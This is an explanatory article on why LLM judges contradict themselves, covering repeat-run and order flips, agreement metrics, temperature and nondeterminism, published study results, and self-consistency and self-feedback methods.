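# Self-consistency and self-feedback methods for making LLM judges more consistent

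## What is an LLM judge, and how can it contradict itself?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score, compare or label texts, usually ones written by other models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a cheaper alternative to human raters for open-ended questions. Such questions have no answer key, and older software could grade the answers only by counting the words they shared with a reference text.

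On benchmarks and public leaderboards, a judge's verdicts determine how models rank. In training, judges stand in for the reward signal that pushes a model towards some outputs and away from others (Yagubyan, 2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*). Companies also run judges on the output of live products, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) puts the number of documented deployments in the hundreds. A team might, for instance, hold back a new version of its chatbot because the judge's average score fell. If the judge would have given different verdicts a minute later, the ranking, the trained model or the release decision could have been different too.

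The judge's verdict is its final output on one item. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two responses to the same question and picks the better one or calls a tie. A short pairwise prompt might read:

> Compare the two responses below for accuracy, relevance and clarity. Explain your reasoning briefly. Then finish with one letter: A if the first response is better, B if the second is, T if they tie.
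>
> Question: Why is the sky blue?
>
> Response A: Air scatters blue light more strongly than red, so blue light reaches us from every part of the sky.
>
> Response B: (four tidy paragraphs that put the colour down to reflection from the sea)

In pointwise scoring, the prompt shows the judge one response and asks for a grade, such as a score from 1 to 10. Some pointwise prompts ask for a label instead. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had judges label a news summary 0 if it was faithful to its article and 1 if it was not.

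Comparing 20 models in pairs takes 190 comparisons per question, while pointwise scoring takes 20 scores. But pointwise scores can miss small differences between two responses, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than comparisons would if the judge model changed.

### Why one prompt can give two verdicts

An LLM works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a number $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software turns those numbers into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how much the draw favours the front-runner:

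$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the judge is about to write its letter, the number for "A" is 0.4 higher than the number for "B", and no other token has a real chance. At temperature 1, repeated runs on exactly the same prompt would give A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. At temperature 0.5, A's share rises to about 69%. At temperature 0, the software skips the random draw and always takes the most probable token, which here is A.

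The random draw that decides the verdict may come much earlier than the letter. The prompt above asks for an explanation first, and each word of the explanation affects the words that follow. If one run's explanation happens to open with the factual mistake in Response B, and another's with how thorough Response B is, the two runs can end in opposite letters, with the model giving each letter a high probability after the explanation that led to it.

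Even at temperature 0, a model that a company serves over the internet often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the total: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks and all the text after it.

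Some models no longer let users change the temperature. TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model*, a vendor's support note, quotes a notice from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error if a request sets the temperature to anything other than the default. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, accepts such a request but ignores the setting, so a researcher who asks for temperature 0 gets the default behaviour without warning.

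### The kinds of contradiction

A judge contradicts itself most plainly when it gives different verdicts on identical prompts. For example, it might receive the sky prompt twice and prefer the short answer once and the long answer once. Repeat-run agreement is the extent to which a judge's verdicts match across identical runs. Papers also call it intra-rater or test-retest reliability. Norman and colleagues, and Tiwari (2026) in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, use "self-consistency" for versions of it. This can be confusing because "self-consistency" is also the name of a method that samples several reasoned answers from a model and keeps the most common one.

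An order flip is a change in the judge's verdict when the two responses swap places. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and described the first as more detailed in its explanation. After the answers were swapped, GPT-4 again described the first as more detailed, although it was now the other answer.

Wording can have the same effect. A judge may pick the short answer when asked which response is better and the long answer when asked which response is of higher quality, even though the task is the same.

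A judge can also contradict itself between formats. It might give the long answer 8 and the short answer 7 when it scores them separately, then prefer the short answer when it sees them together. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. Let $S_x$ and $S_y$ be the two scores, and let $C$ be 1 if response $x$ wins the comparison, −1 if $y$ wins and 0 for a tie. The judge contradicts itself whenever the sign of $S_x - S_y$ differs from $C$. This test is strict, because two responses of slightly different quality will often both get a 4 on a five-point scale, and a judge that then prefers the better one counts as inconsistent even though the scale could not express the difference. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to coarse scales.

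Finally, a judge's comparisons can fail to form a ranking, as when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Randomness can cause this, but a judge with no randomness can also do it if it decides each pair by the difference that stands out most. It might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for completeness. Wang and colleagues also count it as a contradiction when A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C do not tie. This seems more forgivable, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

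Disagreement between two judge models is separate from self-contradiction, since a judge can be perfectly consistent with itself and still disagree with every other judge. Yagubyan also treats the two separately.

### Measuring it

Yagubyan defines the flip rate of an item as the share of repeated runs that do not give the most common verdict. With $N$ runs, of which $n_A$ favour A, $n_B$ favour B and $n_{tie}$ call a tie,

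$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{tie})}{N}$$

If ten runs give seven As, two Bs and a tie, the flip rate is 30%. The chance that two of these runs disagree, which is easily confused with the flip rate, is 51% (23 of the 45 possible pairs). The flip rate can't exceed 50% when there are only two possible verdicts, or two thirds when ties are also allowed.

The prompt, including the order of the responses, also has to stay the same across trials, or the flip rate will measure more than chance. Yagubyan randomised the order in the main experiment, so those flip rates may include some effect of order.

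The order flip rate is the share of items on which the verdict changes when the responses swap places. This includes some chance variation, since a judge that chose at random would change its verdict on half of all swaps without favoring either position. To see whether order itself matters, one also needs to know how often the verdict changes when the same prompt is rerun, or have a measure of which position the judge favors. Norman and colleagues measure the latter by showing each pair in both orders and recording how much the first position's share of wins differs from one half.

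Wang and colleagues measure cycles and inconsistent ties by taking groups of $k$ responses and reporting the share of groups that contain at least one. This share depends heavily on $k$ because larger groups contain more triples. A group of four has four triples and a group of five has ten, so the same judge will generally look worse on larger groups.

All of these are raw rates, and raw rates have a weakness when one verdict is much more common than the rest. Two runs will then often agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from the study of human coders, corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

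$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement one would expect if the labels had nothing to do with the items. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Anything below 0 is worse than chance. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes 0.8 as the level that computational linguists have settled on for calling labels reliable, with somewhat lower values acceptable in some circumstances.

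Haldar and Hockenmaier give a case that shows why the correction matters. Suppose 95% of a judge's labels are "faithful" and 5% are "unfaithful". Two labels drawn at random from that pool are both "faithful" with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and both "unfaithful" with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%. If two runs of the judge agree on 90% of items, observed disagreement is 0.10, expected disagreement is 0.095, and

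$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.10}{0.095} \approx -0.05$$

Two runs of a judge can agree on 90% of summaries and still be worthless for finding unfaithful ones. Suppose the judge labels 100 summaries twice, and ten of the 200 labels are "unfaithful". If the runs disagree on ten summaries, each disagreement accounts for one "unfaithful" label, so the judge never flagged the same summary twice. If the labels were split evenly between the two categories, the same 90% agreement would give an alpha of 0.8, because chance agreement would be only 50%.

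Alpha can also account for how far apart two verdicts are. For labels with no order, every mismatch counts the same. For scores, one standard choice is the squared difference, so a 3 and a 7 count as sixteen times the disagreement of a 3 and a 4. Haldar and Hockenmaier treat pairwise verdicts as ordered, with a tie falling between a win for A and a win for B, so a switch from A to a tie is a smaller disagreement than a switch from A to B.

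Alpha can be low even when verdicts rarely change. A judge that gives nearly every response a 9 will rarely change its score, but its alpha may be close to zero because the few scores other than 9 fall on different responses from run to run. The flip rate shows how often a rerun would change a verdict, while alpha better shows whether the judge consistently tells items apart.

### Noise, systematic error and correctness

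None of these measures takes into account which answer is right. On the sky question, the short response is correct and the long one is not. One judge might prefer the short response in 70% of runs, while another, biased toward longer responses, prefers the long one in 70% of runs. Both judges have a flip rate of 30%, and the chance that two runs disagree is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% for both, so repeat-run agreement cannot distinguish them. The first judge's mistakes are sampling noise, meaning variation that comes from random decoding. A vote over many runs would make that judge almost always right on this item, but it would make the biased judge almost always wrong.

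The second judge makes a systematic error, one that recurs in most runs. With scores, the two kinds of error separate neatly. If a judge's scores are off by $b$ on average and scatter around that average with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of the mean of $N$ independent runs is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Suppose the long response deserves a 3, but the judge's scores scatter around 7 with a standard deviation of 1. The expected squared error is 16 + 1 = 17 for a single run and 16 + 1/25 = 16.04 for the mean of 25 runs. Averaging makes the score look far more trustworthy because it removes 96% of the noise variance, but it removes less than 6% of the total error.

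Whether a judge's error is systematic depends on what stays fixed between runs. If a judge prefers whichever response comes first, repeating identical runs won't remove that bias. Reversing the order in half the runs can cancel it out, since the bias then favours each response equally often. Reversing the order won't cancel a preference for longer responses, because the same response is longer in either position.

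A judge can therefore be perfectly consistent and still useless. Norman and colleagues describe a judge that always picks the first response, so it agrees with itself on every rerun but ignores the content. Tiwari measures consistency by comparing each judge's three scores for a response with one another, and separately measures agreement with humans by comparing the mean of those scores with the average score from nine human raters. Human ratings are only a reference point, and a better one for matters of taste than for questions with a factual answer.

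Artstein writes that human annotators must be reliable for their labels to be correct, but that reliability does not guarantee correctness. For an LLM judge, the procedure that produces the final verdict has to be reliable, and that procedure may involve more than one run. Single runs of the judge that prefers the short response 70% of the time are unreliable, but a majority vote over many runs is both consistent and correct.

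## How often do LLM judges contradict themselves?

In published studies, an LLM judge run twice under identical conditions contradicts itself in about 0.1% to 26% of comparisons. The studies used different judges, temperatures and material, so no single number describes LLM judges in general.

### Three judges with sampling on

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-32B, and a smaller model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model judged every item three times, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6.

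The items came from three benchmarks. In SummaC, the judge labels a news summary as faithful or unfaithful to its article. In SummEval, it scores a summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. In MT-Bench, it reads two models' answers to a question and a follow-up, then picks the better model or calls a tie. Haldar and Hockenmaier used the 761 MT-Bench comparisons that at least two people had also judged.

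On SummaC, alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for the DeepSeek model and 0.79 for Qwen. Only Qwen came close to the conventional threshold of 0.8. All three scored lower on MT-Bench, at 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively.

Even Qwen, the most consistent of the three judges, gave the same verdict in all three MT-Bench runs on only 61.3% of items. This measure is stricter than a flip rate because one differing verdict makes the whole item count as inconsistent, so the result looks worse than most published flip rates. If the other 38.7% of items all split two to one, the flip rate is 12.9%, and two random runs disagree on 25.8% of items. Yagubyan found a similar average flip rate, 13.6%, over 50 runs of two OpenAI models.

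Consistency also depended on what the judge was scoring. On SummEval, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges' self-agreement, measured by alpha, was fairly high for coherence and factual consistency but very low for fluency. Their fluency scores may still have varied little, since alpha is also low when nearly all the scores are the same.

Changing the prompt did not help. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried adding ten labelled examples to the SummaC prompt, asking the judge to think step by step, and doing both. Alpha fell in every case, by at most 0.015.

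Some of the inconsistency probably arises because the answers being compared are close in quality. On MT-Bench, alpha between different human raters was only 0.48, lower than Qwen's agreement with itself. But two people can disagree because their tastes differ, while a rerun involves the same judge, so this doesn't show that Qwen is more consistent than a person. Testing that would require data from one person judging the same pair twice, which the benchmarks don't contain.

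### Seventeen judges at temperature 0

Norman and colleagues found far higher repeat-run agreement. They ran 17 judges, including some of the strongest models released by April 2026, three to five times per item at temperature 0. The items were 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench and 350 from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one response is objectively better, for instance because its math is correct. They also showed each pair in both orders. The table gives results for seven of the judges and the average for all 17.

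| Judge | MT-Bench: alpha | MT-Bench: order flips | JudgeBench: alpha | JudgeBench: order flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 0.933 | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 0.892 | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.878 | 15.6% |
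| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 0.944 | 9.9% | 0.913 | 17.3% |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat-run agreement of all 17 judges on both benchmarks. It also had the most order flips on MT-Bench and the second most on JudgeBench.

To see how much of this is due to order, it helps to turn alpha back into a rate of disagreement. Rearranging the definition of alpha gives

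$$D_o = (1 - \alpha)\,D_e$$

If a judge's verdicts split evenly between the two positions and ties are rare, the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$, is about 0.5. An alpha of 0.992 then means that two identical runs of Qwen 3 8B disagree on about 0.4% of MT-Bench items. But swapping the order of the responses changes its verdict on 18.9% of items. Almost all of those flips are therefore systematic, and rerunning the same prompt would not reveal them.

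For MiniMax M2.7, the same calculation gives about 6% disagreement between reruns, compared with 18.1% order flips, so chance could account for a larger share of the flips. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on JudgeBench, the figures are about 1% and 2%, so any effect of order would be small.

Thirteen of the 17 judges had more order flips on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. This may be because a judge chooses by position when it can't tell which response is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were each right on about 96% of JudgeBench items, excluding ties, and both flipped less there than on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 3 8B were right on only about two thirds of JudgeBench items and flipped on a quarter to more than a third.

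### Why the two studies differ so much

The contrast is largest between two versions of Llama on MT-Bench. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured an alpha of 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, while Norman and colleagues measured 0.954 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The choice of statistic can't explain a gap this large, because the raw disagreement rates also differ. Two runs of Qwen3-32B disagreed on about 26% of items, compared with roughly 3% for an average judge at temperature 0. The number of runs doesn't explain the gap either, because more runs make alpha more precise without raising it. Haldar and Hockenmaier saw no significant change with up to ten runs.

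Temperature is the most likely cause, since one study used 0.6 and the other used 0. The best direct evidence comes from Yagubyan, who ran the same two judges on the same questions at temperatures of 1 and 0. Lowering the temperature reduced the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Reasoning may also contribute to the gap. The Qwen and DeepSeek judges in the earlier study write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives chance more opportunities to change the verdict. Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off or minimized it where they could. But reasoning can't explain the whole gap, because Llama 3.1 has no separate reasoning mode and was the least consistent judge.

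The studies also had no judge model in common. Haldar and Hockenmaier used only the MT-Bench items with several human ratings and gave the judge reference answers for mathematics questions, while Norman and colleagues used a single template throughout. Neither study measured the same judge's agreement across repeated runs on MT-Bench at both temperatures, so their results do not show how much of the difference is due to temperature.

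### Does temperature 0 solve the problem?

Setting the temperature to 0 usually makes a judge much more consistent, but many judges still change some verdicts. At that setting, GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict on 7 of Yagubyan's 29 questions, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them. If Yagubyan again randomised the order of the responses, some of these flips could have been caused by the changed order.

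A larger experiment rules that out. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) kept the order fixed and ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0, through one cloud platform. The judges compared ten models' answers with those of an older version of GPT-4 on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, written by real chatbot users, and 805 prompts from AlpacaEval 2.

Ayyagari reports the rate at which two runs disagree, which is normally higher than the flip rate. On Arena-Hard, the disagreement rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate was 9.71%, for Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Ayyagari suggests rounding differences and the way servers distribute requests as likely causes but did not test them. The true rates could be higher, because the platform may sometimes have returned a stored answer instead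 of running the judge again.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, pairs of runs disagreed roughly 40% of the time.

These contradictions affect rankings less than individual verdicts, because a ranking averages over hundreds of comparisons. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the top one, three and five models were the same in every run. But with Sonnet 4.5, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs, as models with nearly equal scores switched order.

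Even for one judge, the rate can vary between experiments. In an earlier test, Ayyagari had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare two Gemini models on 80 Arena-Hard prompts. Two runs disagreed 2.9% of the time, over 20 times the rate in the main experiment. The main experiment's comparisons with an old GPT-4 model were probably easier, but Ayyagari also changed the judge's verdict format, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

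Smaller tests at temperature 0 give a similarly mixed picture:

- Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, asked three older models five times whether answers matched a reference answer. The true-or-false verdicts stayed the same while the explanations varied.
- In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three judges graded 15 answers to the Thai bar exam three times each. Alpha was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.
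- *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that frontier judges changed 2–9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the prompt or added a random string to it.

A more consistent judge is also not necessarily more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this on SummaC by running the judge once without sampling, running it once with sampling, and taking the majority label from three sampled runs. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on faithful summaries with its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%.

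| Judge | Sampling off | One sampled run (average ± standard deviation) | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.4% | 59.1% ± 2.06 | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.3% | 69.8% ± 0.50 | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2% | 79.4% ± 0.32 | 80.6% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching sampling off hurts performance, but the table supports this only weakly. Accuracy was 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points lower than with one sampled run, and none of these losses is larger than the standard deviation between sampled runs. A safer conclusion is that switching sampling off made little difference to accuracy.

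The majority vote beat the unsampled judge by 3.0 points for Llama and DeepSeek and by 1.4 points for Qwen, but it took three times as many runs. For DeepSeek and Qwen, it also beat the best of the three individual runs. The vote may do better than the unsampled judge because one bad step can decide the verdict in a single run, whereas two sampled runs can outvote a third that contains a bad step. Three new runs could still produce a different majority, and the study did not measure how often that happens.

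Other studies find that temperature has little effect on the accuracy of a single run. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), where judges assessed how well AI agents used software tools, Qwen3-32B's agreement with the benchmark varied by at most 0.6 points between temperatures of 0.3 and 1. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), a single run was right 71–73% of the time at every temperature from 0 to 1.

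Temperature mattered more in that second study once the researchers combined eight runs. Accuracy then rose from 72.5% to 77.1% at temperature 0, and from 71.7% to 81.5% at temperature 1. Runs at temperature 0 resemble one another, so combining them helps less. For a single run, temperature 0 gives some repeatability with little or no loss of accuracy. If a team can combine several runs, it may be worth keeping sampling on.

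Combining runs doesn't always help, however. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that search the web and write research reports, tested 11 judge configurations on 402 yes-or-no criteria with human labels. A majority vote improved accuracy by at most 0.42 points in any configuration. Setting the temperature to 0 increased how often all three runs agreed, from 94.5% to 98.0% of criteria for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 91.3% to 94.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

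Gemini 3.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off, one of the LifeSearch judges, gave identical decisions in all three runs on 99.0% of criteria, but it was right only 75.6% of the time. It must therefore have been wrong in all three runs on at least 23% of criteria, and no vote among those runs could correct these errors.

A lower temperature also mainly reduces scatter in scores. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times each for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The standard deviation of its scores for the same response was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The correlation between its average scores and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. This stable correlation doesn't show that single scores rank responses equally well at every temperature, because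 the researchers averaged five scores per response and chose responses from three widely separated levels.

Lowering the temperature does even less for contradictions that don't come from random sampling. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable two Qwen3 judges' verdicts were on individual pairs, and how often their comparisons failed to form a consistent ranking. Neither measure changed much between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9. On the harder of two test sets, the smaller judge's pair instability was 0.379 at both temperatures.

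### Different criteria and languages

A judge can give consistent verdicts on identical text but change its verdict when the same content appears in another language. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six judges. This differs from rerunning a prompt, but chance also affects the results because the researchers left the temperature at its default.

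They used 300 requests for advice or automated decisions in areas such as lending and hiring, and 56 overtly harmful requests, such as ones involving violence or crime. GPT-4o-mini answered them all. The researchers translated each request and answer from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and the judges answered six yes-or-no questions about every version. The table shows the lowest and highest alpha among the judges, measured across the six languages.

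| Question about the response | Advice and decisions | Overtly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.00–0.86 | 0.86–0.99 |
| Is it safe? | 0.09–0.58 | 0.37–0.80 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.20–0.77 | 0.42–1.00 |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 0.39–0.83 | 0.53–0.88 |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.63–0.97 | 0.20–0.99 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.09–0.75 | 0.02–0.80 |

The judges were most consistent about refusals of overtly harmful requests, which are usually easy to recognise in any language. They were much less consistent about whether advice was safe. In one example, GPT-4o-mini predicted a woman's credit score from her financial details without any disclaimer. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the English version of this response safe and the Hindi version unsafe. It cited the missing disclaimer only for the Hindi version.

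Some of the low alphas come from judges that almost always gave the same label. Command-A, a model from Cohere, had an alpha of only 0.09 on the safety of advice, although its labels matched across languages 98.7% of the time. It flagged few responses as unsafe, and it mostly did not flag the same responses in other languages.

These alphas pool all six languages, so they don't show which language has the least consistent verdicts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do report agreement between different judges by language. For refusals in the advice set, it was 0.60 in Arabic and Hindi but 0.05 in Telugu. Refusals were so rare in that set that a few verdicts could produce this gap, and the judges' raw agreement was above 99% in all three languages.

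The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each advice response in ten ways, such as making it more formal or moving the conclusion to the start. Alpha across these versions was 0.63–0.82 for refusals but only 0.24–0.47 for whether the response included an explanation. The second result may understate the judges' consistency, because one of the rewrites cut the response to one or two sentences. This could easily remove the explanation, in which case a judge would be right to change its verdict.

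## What do "internal consistency" and "self-feedback" mean?

Developers can use a model's repeated answers, or samples, in many ways to improve on a single answer. For example, software can take a vote among the samples, the model can criticise them, or developers can retrain the model on the ones that look best. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) surveys these methods and puts them in one framework. Internal consistency is agreement among a model's own samples. (Psychologists use the term differently, for agreement among the items of a test.) Self-feedback means that a model evaluates its samples and uses the result to update either its answer or itself.

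The survey is about reasoning and hallucination, so most of its methods aim to make models better at answering questions or less likely to present false statements as fact. Judging comes up mainly under preference learning, where a model's verdicts on outputs become training data. The framework still applies to LLM judges, because a verdict is a sampled answer like any other, but showing that a method improves answers to maths problems doesn't show that it improves verdicts.

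### Measuring agreement among samples

The framework starts with a set of $n$ samples, $Y = \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}$, drawn from one model on one query. The samples can come from three levels of the model:

- **Text:** complete responses, such as five answers to the same question.
- **Token choices:** the tokens the model produces under different rules for choosing the next one.
- **Hidden states:** the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next while it processes the text.

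To compare the samples, one extracts an answer $a_i$ from each, such as the number at the end of a response, and measures how much the answers vary. Two common measures are variance and entropy:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - \bar{a})^2 \qquad\qquad H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the mean answer and $p_v$ is the share of samples that give answer $v$. Internal consistency is the negative of either measure, so it reaches its maximum of zero when all the samples agree.

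Suppose a model answers a counting question five times with 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The mean is 3.4. Three answers are 0.4 away from it and two are 0.6 away, so the variance is (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36)/5 = 0.24. Entropy depends only on the share of each answer, here 60% and 40%, which gives 0.971 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two possible answers.

The choice of measure matters more for a judge because entropy ignores the distance between scores. Suppose a judge scores one response 8, 8, 8, 7, 7 and another 8, 8, 8, 2, 2. The scores nearly agree for the first response and conflict sharply for the second, and their variances reflect this, at 0.24 and 8.64. But both sets have the same entropy, 0.971 bits, and the same flip rate, 40%.

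Variance needs numbers, so it doesn't apply to labels such as "faithful" and "unfaithful" until someone codes them as 0 and 1. It also depends on the scale, since the same degree of disagreement produces a much larger variance on a 100-point scale than on a five-point one. Entropy or the flip rate is a more natural choice for pairwise verdicts and labels, while variance is usually more useful for judging how misleading a single run's score might be.

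The level at which consistency is measured also matters, because a judge can be consistent at one level and inconsistent at another. When a judge explains itself before giving a verdict, the explanation can determine whether it picks A or B. If half the runs end in A and half in B, and each run gives its final letter a probability of 99%, the entropy of the final token choice is 0.08 bits within a single run, but the entropy of the verdict across runs is one bit. Someone who read the probabilities from one run would therefore conclude that the judge was sure, even though its verdicts are evenly split.

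A judge's hidden states may contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models while they scored the SummEval summaries. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Only a few features separated high-scoring from low-scoring summaries, and these were mostly in later layers and differed between criteria. The researchers then fitted probes, small models that predict expert ratings from a few dozen of these features. The probes usually agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did.

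Some of that advantage may come from fitting the probes to expert ratings, since the probes could learn how strict the experts were while the judges had to estimate it. The result also concerns accuracy rather than consistency. But it suggests that a judge can give an inaccurate score because of how it turns its internal state into a number, not only because it fails to detect what is good or bad about the text.

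### The hourglass experiment

Liang and colleagues compared the three levels in a small experiment on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 8B. The answers indicated by the hidden states were scattered in the early layers and converged in later ones. Agreement was high when the model chose tokens, but the complete responses spread out again. Liang and colleagues call this pattern the "hourglass evolution" of internal consistency, after its wide ends and narrow middle.

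The last part of the pattern is plausible because a longer text involves more random draws. If the same holds for judges, verdicts read from a judge's probabilities should be steadier than verdicts sampled as written text.

The experiment is too small to establish this, though, because it used only one query and a handful of samples. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, five samples will all agree in about 9% of cases and split four to one in another 34%. Entropy measured from five samples would average 0.80 bits, when the true value is 0.97. A difference in agreement between two levels could therefore be luck, and a different query might produce a different shape.

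The samples at each level also differ. Layers disagree within a single run, while the model is computing an answer, whereas a user sees disagreement between responses when asking the same question again. A model's early layers could disagree widely even if it gives the same answer every time. The hourglass is best read as an illustration of the framework, and it came from a model answering a question, not a judge comparing responses.

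### SelfEvaluate and SelfUpdate

Self-feedback has two steps. In SelfEvaluate, the model's samples produce a signal $s$ about how well they agree or where they go wrong. In SelfUpdate, that signal changes either the answer, from $y$ to $y'$, or the model, from $M$ to $M'$. In simplified notation:

$$s = \text{SelfEvaluate}(M, Y) \qquad\qquad y' \text{ or } M' = \text{SelfUpdate}(M, Y, s)$$

The signal can take several forms. In voting, it is a scalar (a number). If a judge compares the two answers about the blue sky five times and picks the short one four times, SelfEvaluate produces the vote shares, 80% and 20%, and SelfUpdate returns the short answer. This is the self-consistency method applied to verdicts. The term "self-evaluation" fits voting only loosely, because ordinary software counts the votes and the model never sees its other samples.

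A written critique is a textual signal. The judge might reread its verdict for the long answer and write that it gave credit for four tidy paragraphs without checking the claim about reflection from the sea. It then judges again with that comment in the prompt. A critique can correct a mistake that the judge would repeat in every vote, but the critic is the same model, so it may miss the mistake too. The critique can also lead the judge to replace a correct verdict with a wrong one.

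A contrastive signal comes from the differences between samples. In Self-Contrast, a model compares its different answers, writes a checklist from the differences and revises. Researchers built and tested the method for question answering, and the survey's reading list puts it next to self-consistency among the reasoning methods. For a judge, one explanation might mention the sea while another doesn't. The checklist would then include verifying where the blue light comes from, which is much more specific than "check your work". The method has few differences to use when all the samples make the same mistake for the same reason.

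These methods also differ in how much computation they need. A vote over five runs takes five times as much as a single verdict, although the runs can happen at the same time. Critique needs at least two more calls to the model after the first verdict, one for the comment and then one for the revision, and these have to happen in order. Updating the model takes a lot of computation at the start, but the retrained judge can then give its verdict in a single run.

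### "Consistency is (almost) correctness"

Self-feedback would be of limited use if it only made models agree with themselves. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that as a model becomes more internally consistent, it usually becomes more correct too, which they call "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". They reason that most training text is right about most things, so the model's most common answer should tend to be right and its occasional departures from that answer should tend to be errors.

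This is also why the survey's answer to its own question, "Does Self-Feedback Really Work?", is a heavily qualified yes. Self-feedback can make a model more consistent, but whether the model also becomes more accurate depends on how well its dominant answers match the world, which is why the hypothesis includes the word "almost". The yes excludes cases where the model has learned something false or a bad habit that it applies every time.

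The argument seems weaker for judges than for factual questions. A model's training data may include thousands of correct statements about why the sky is blue, but it probably includes nothing about which of two newly written answers is better. The model has to rely on general habits of evaluation, which may include a preference for long or confident answers.

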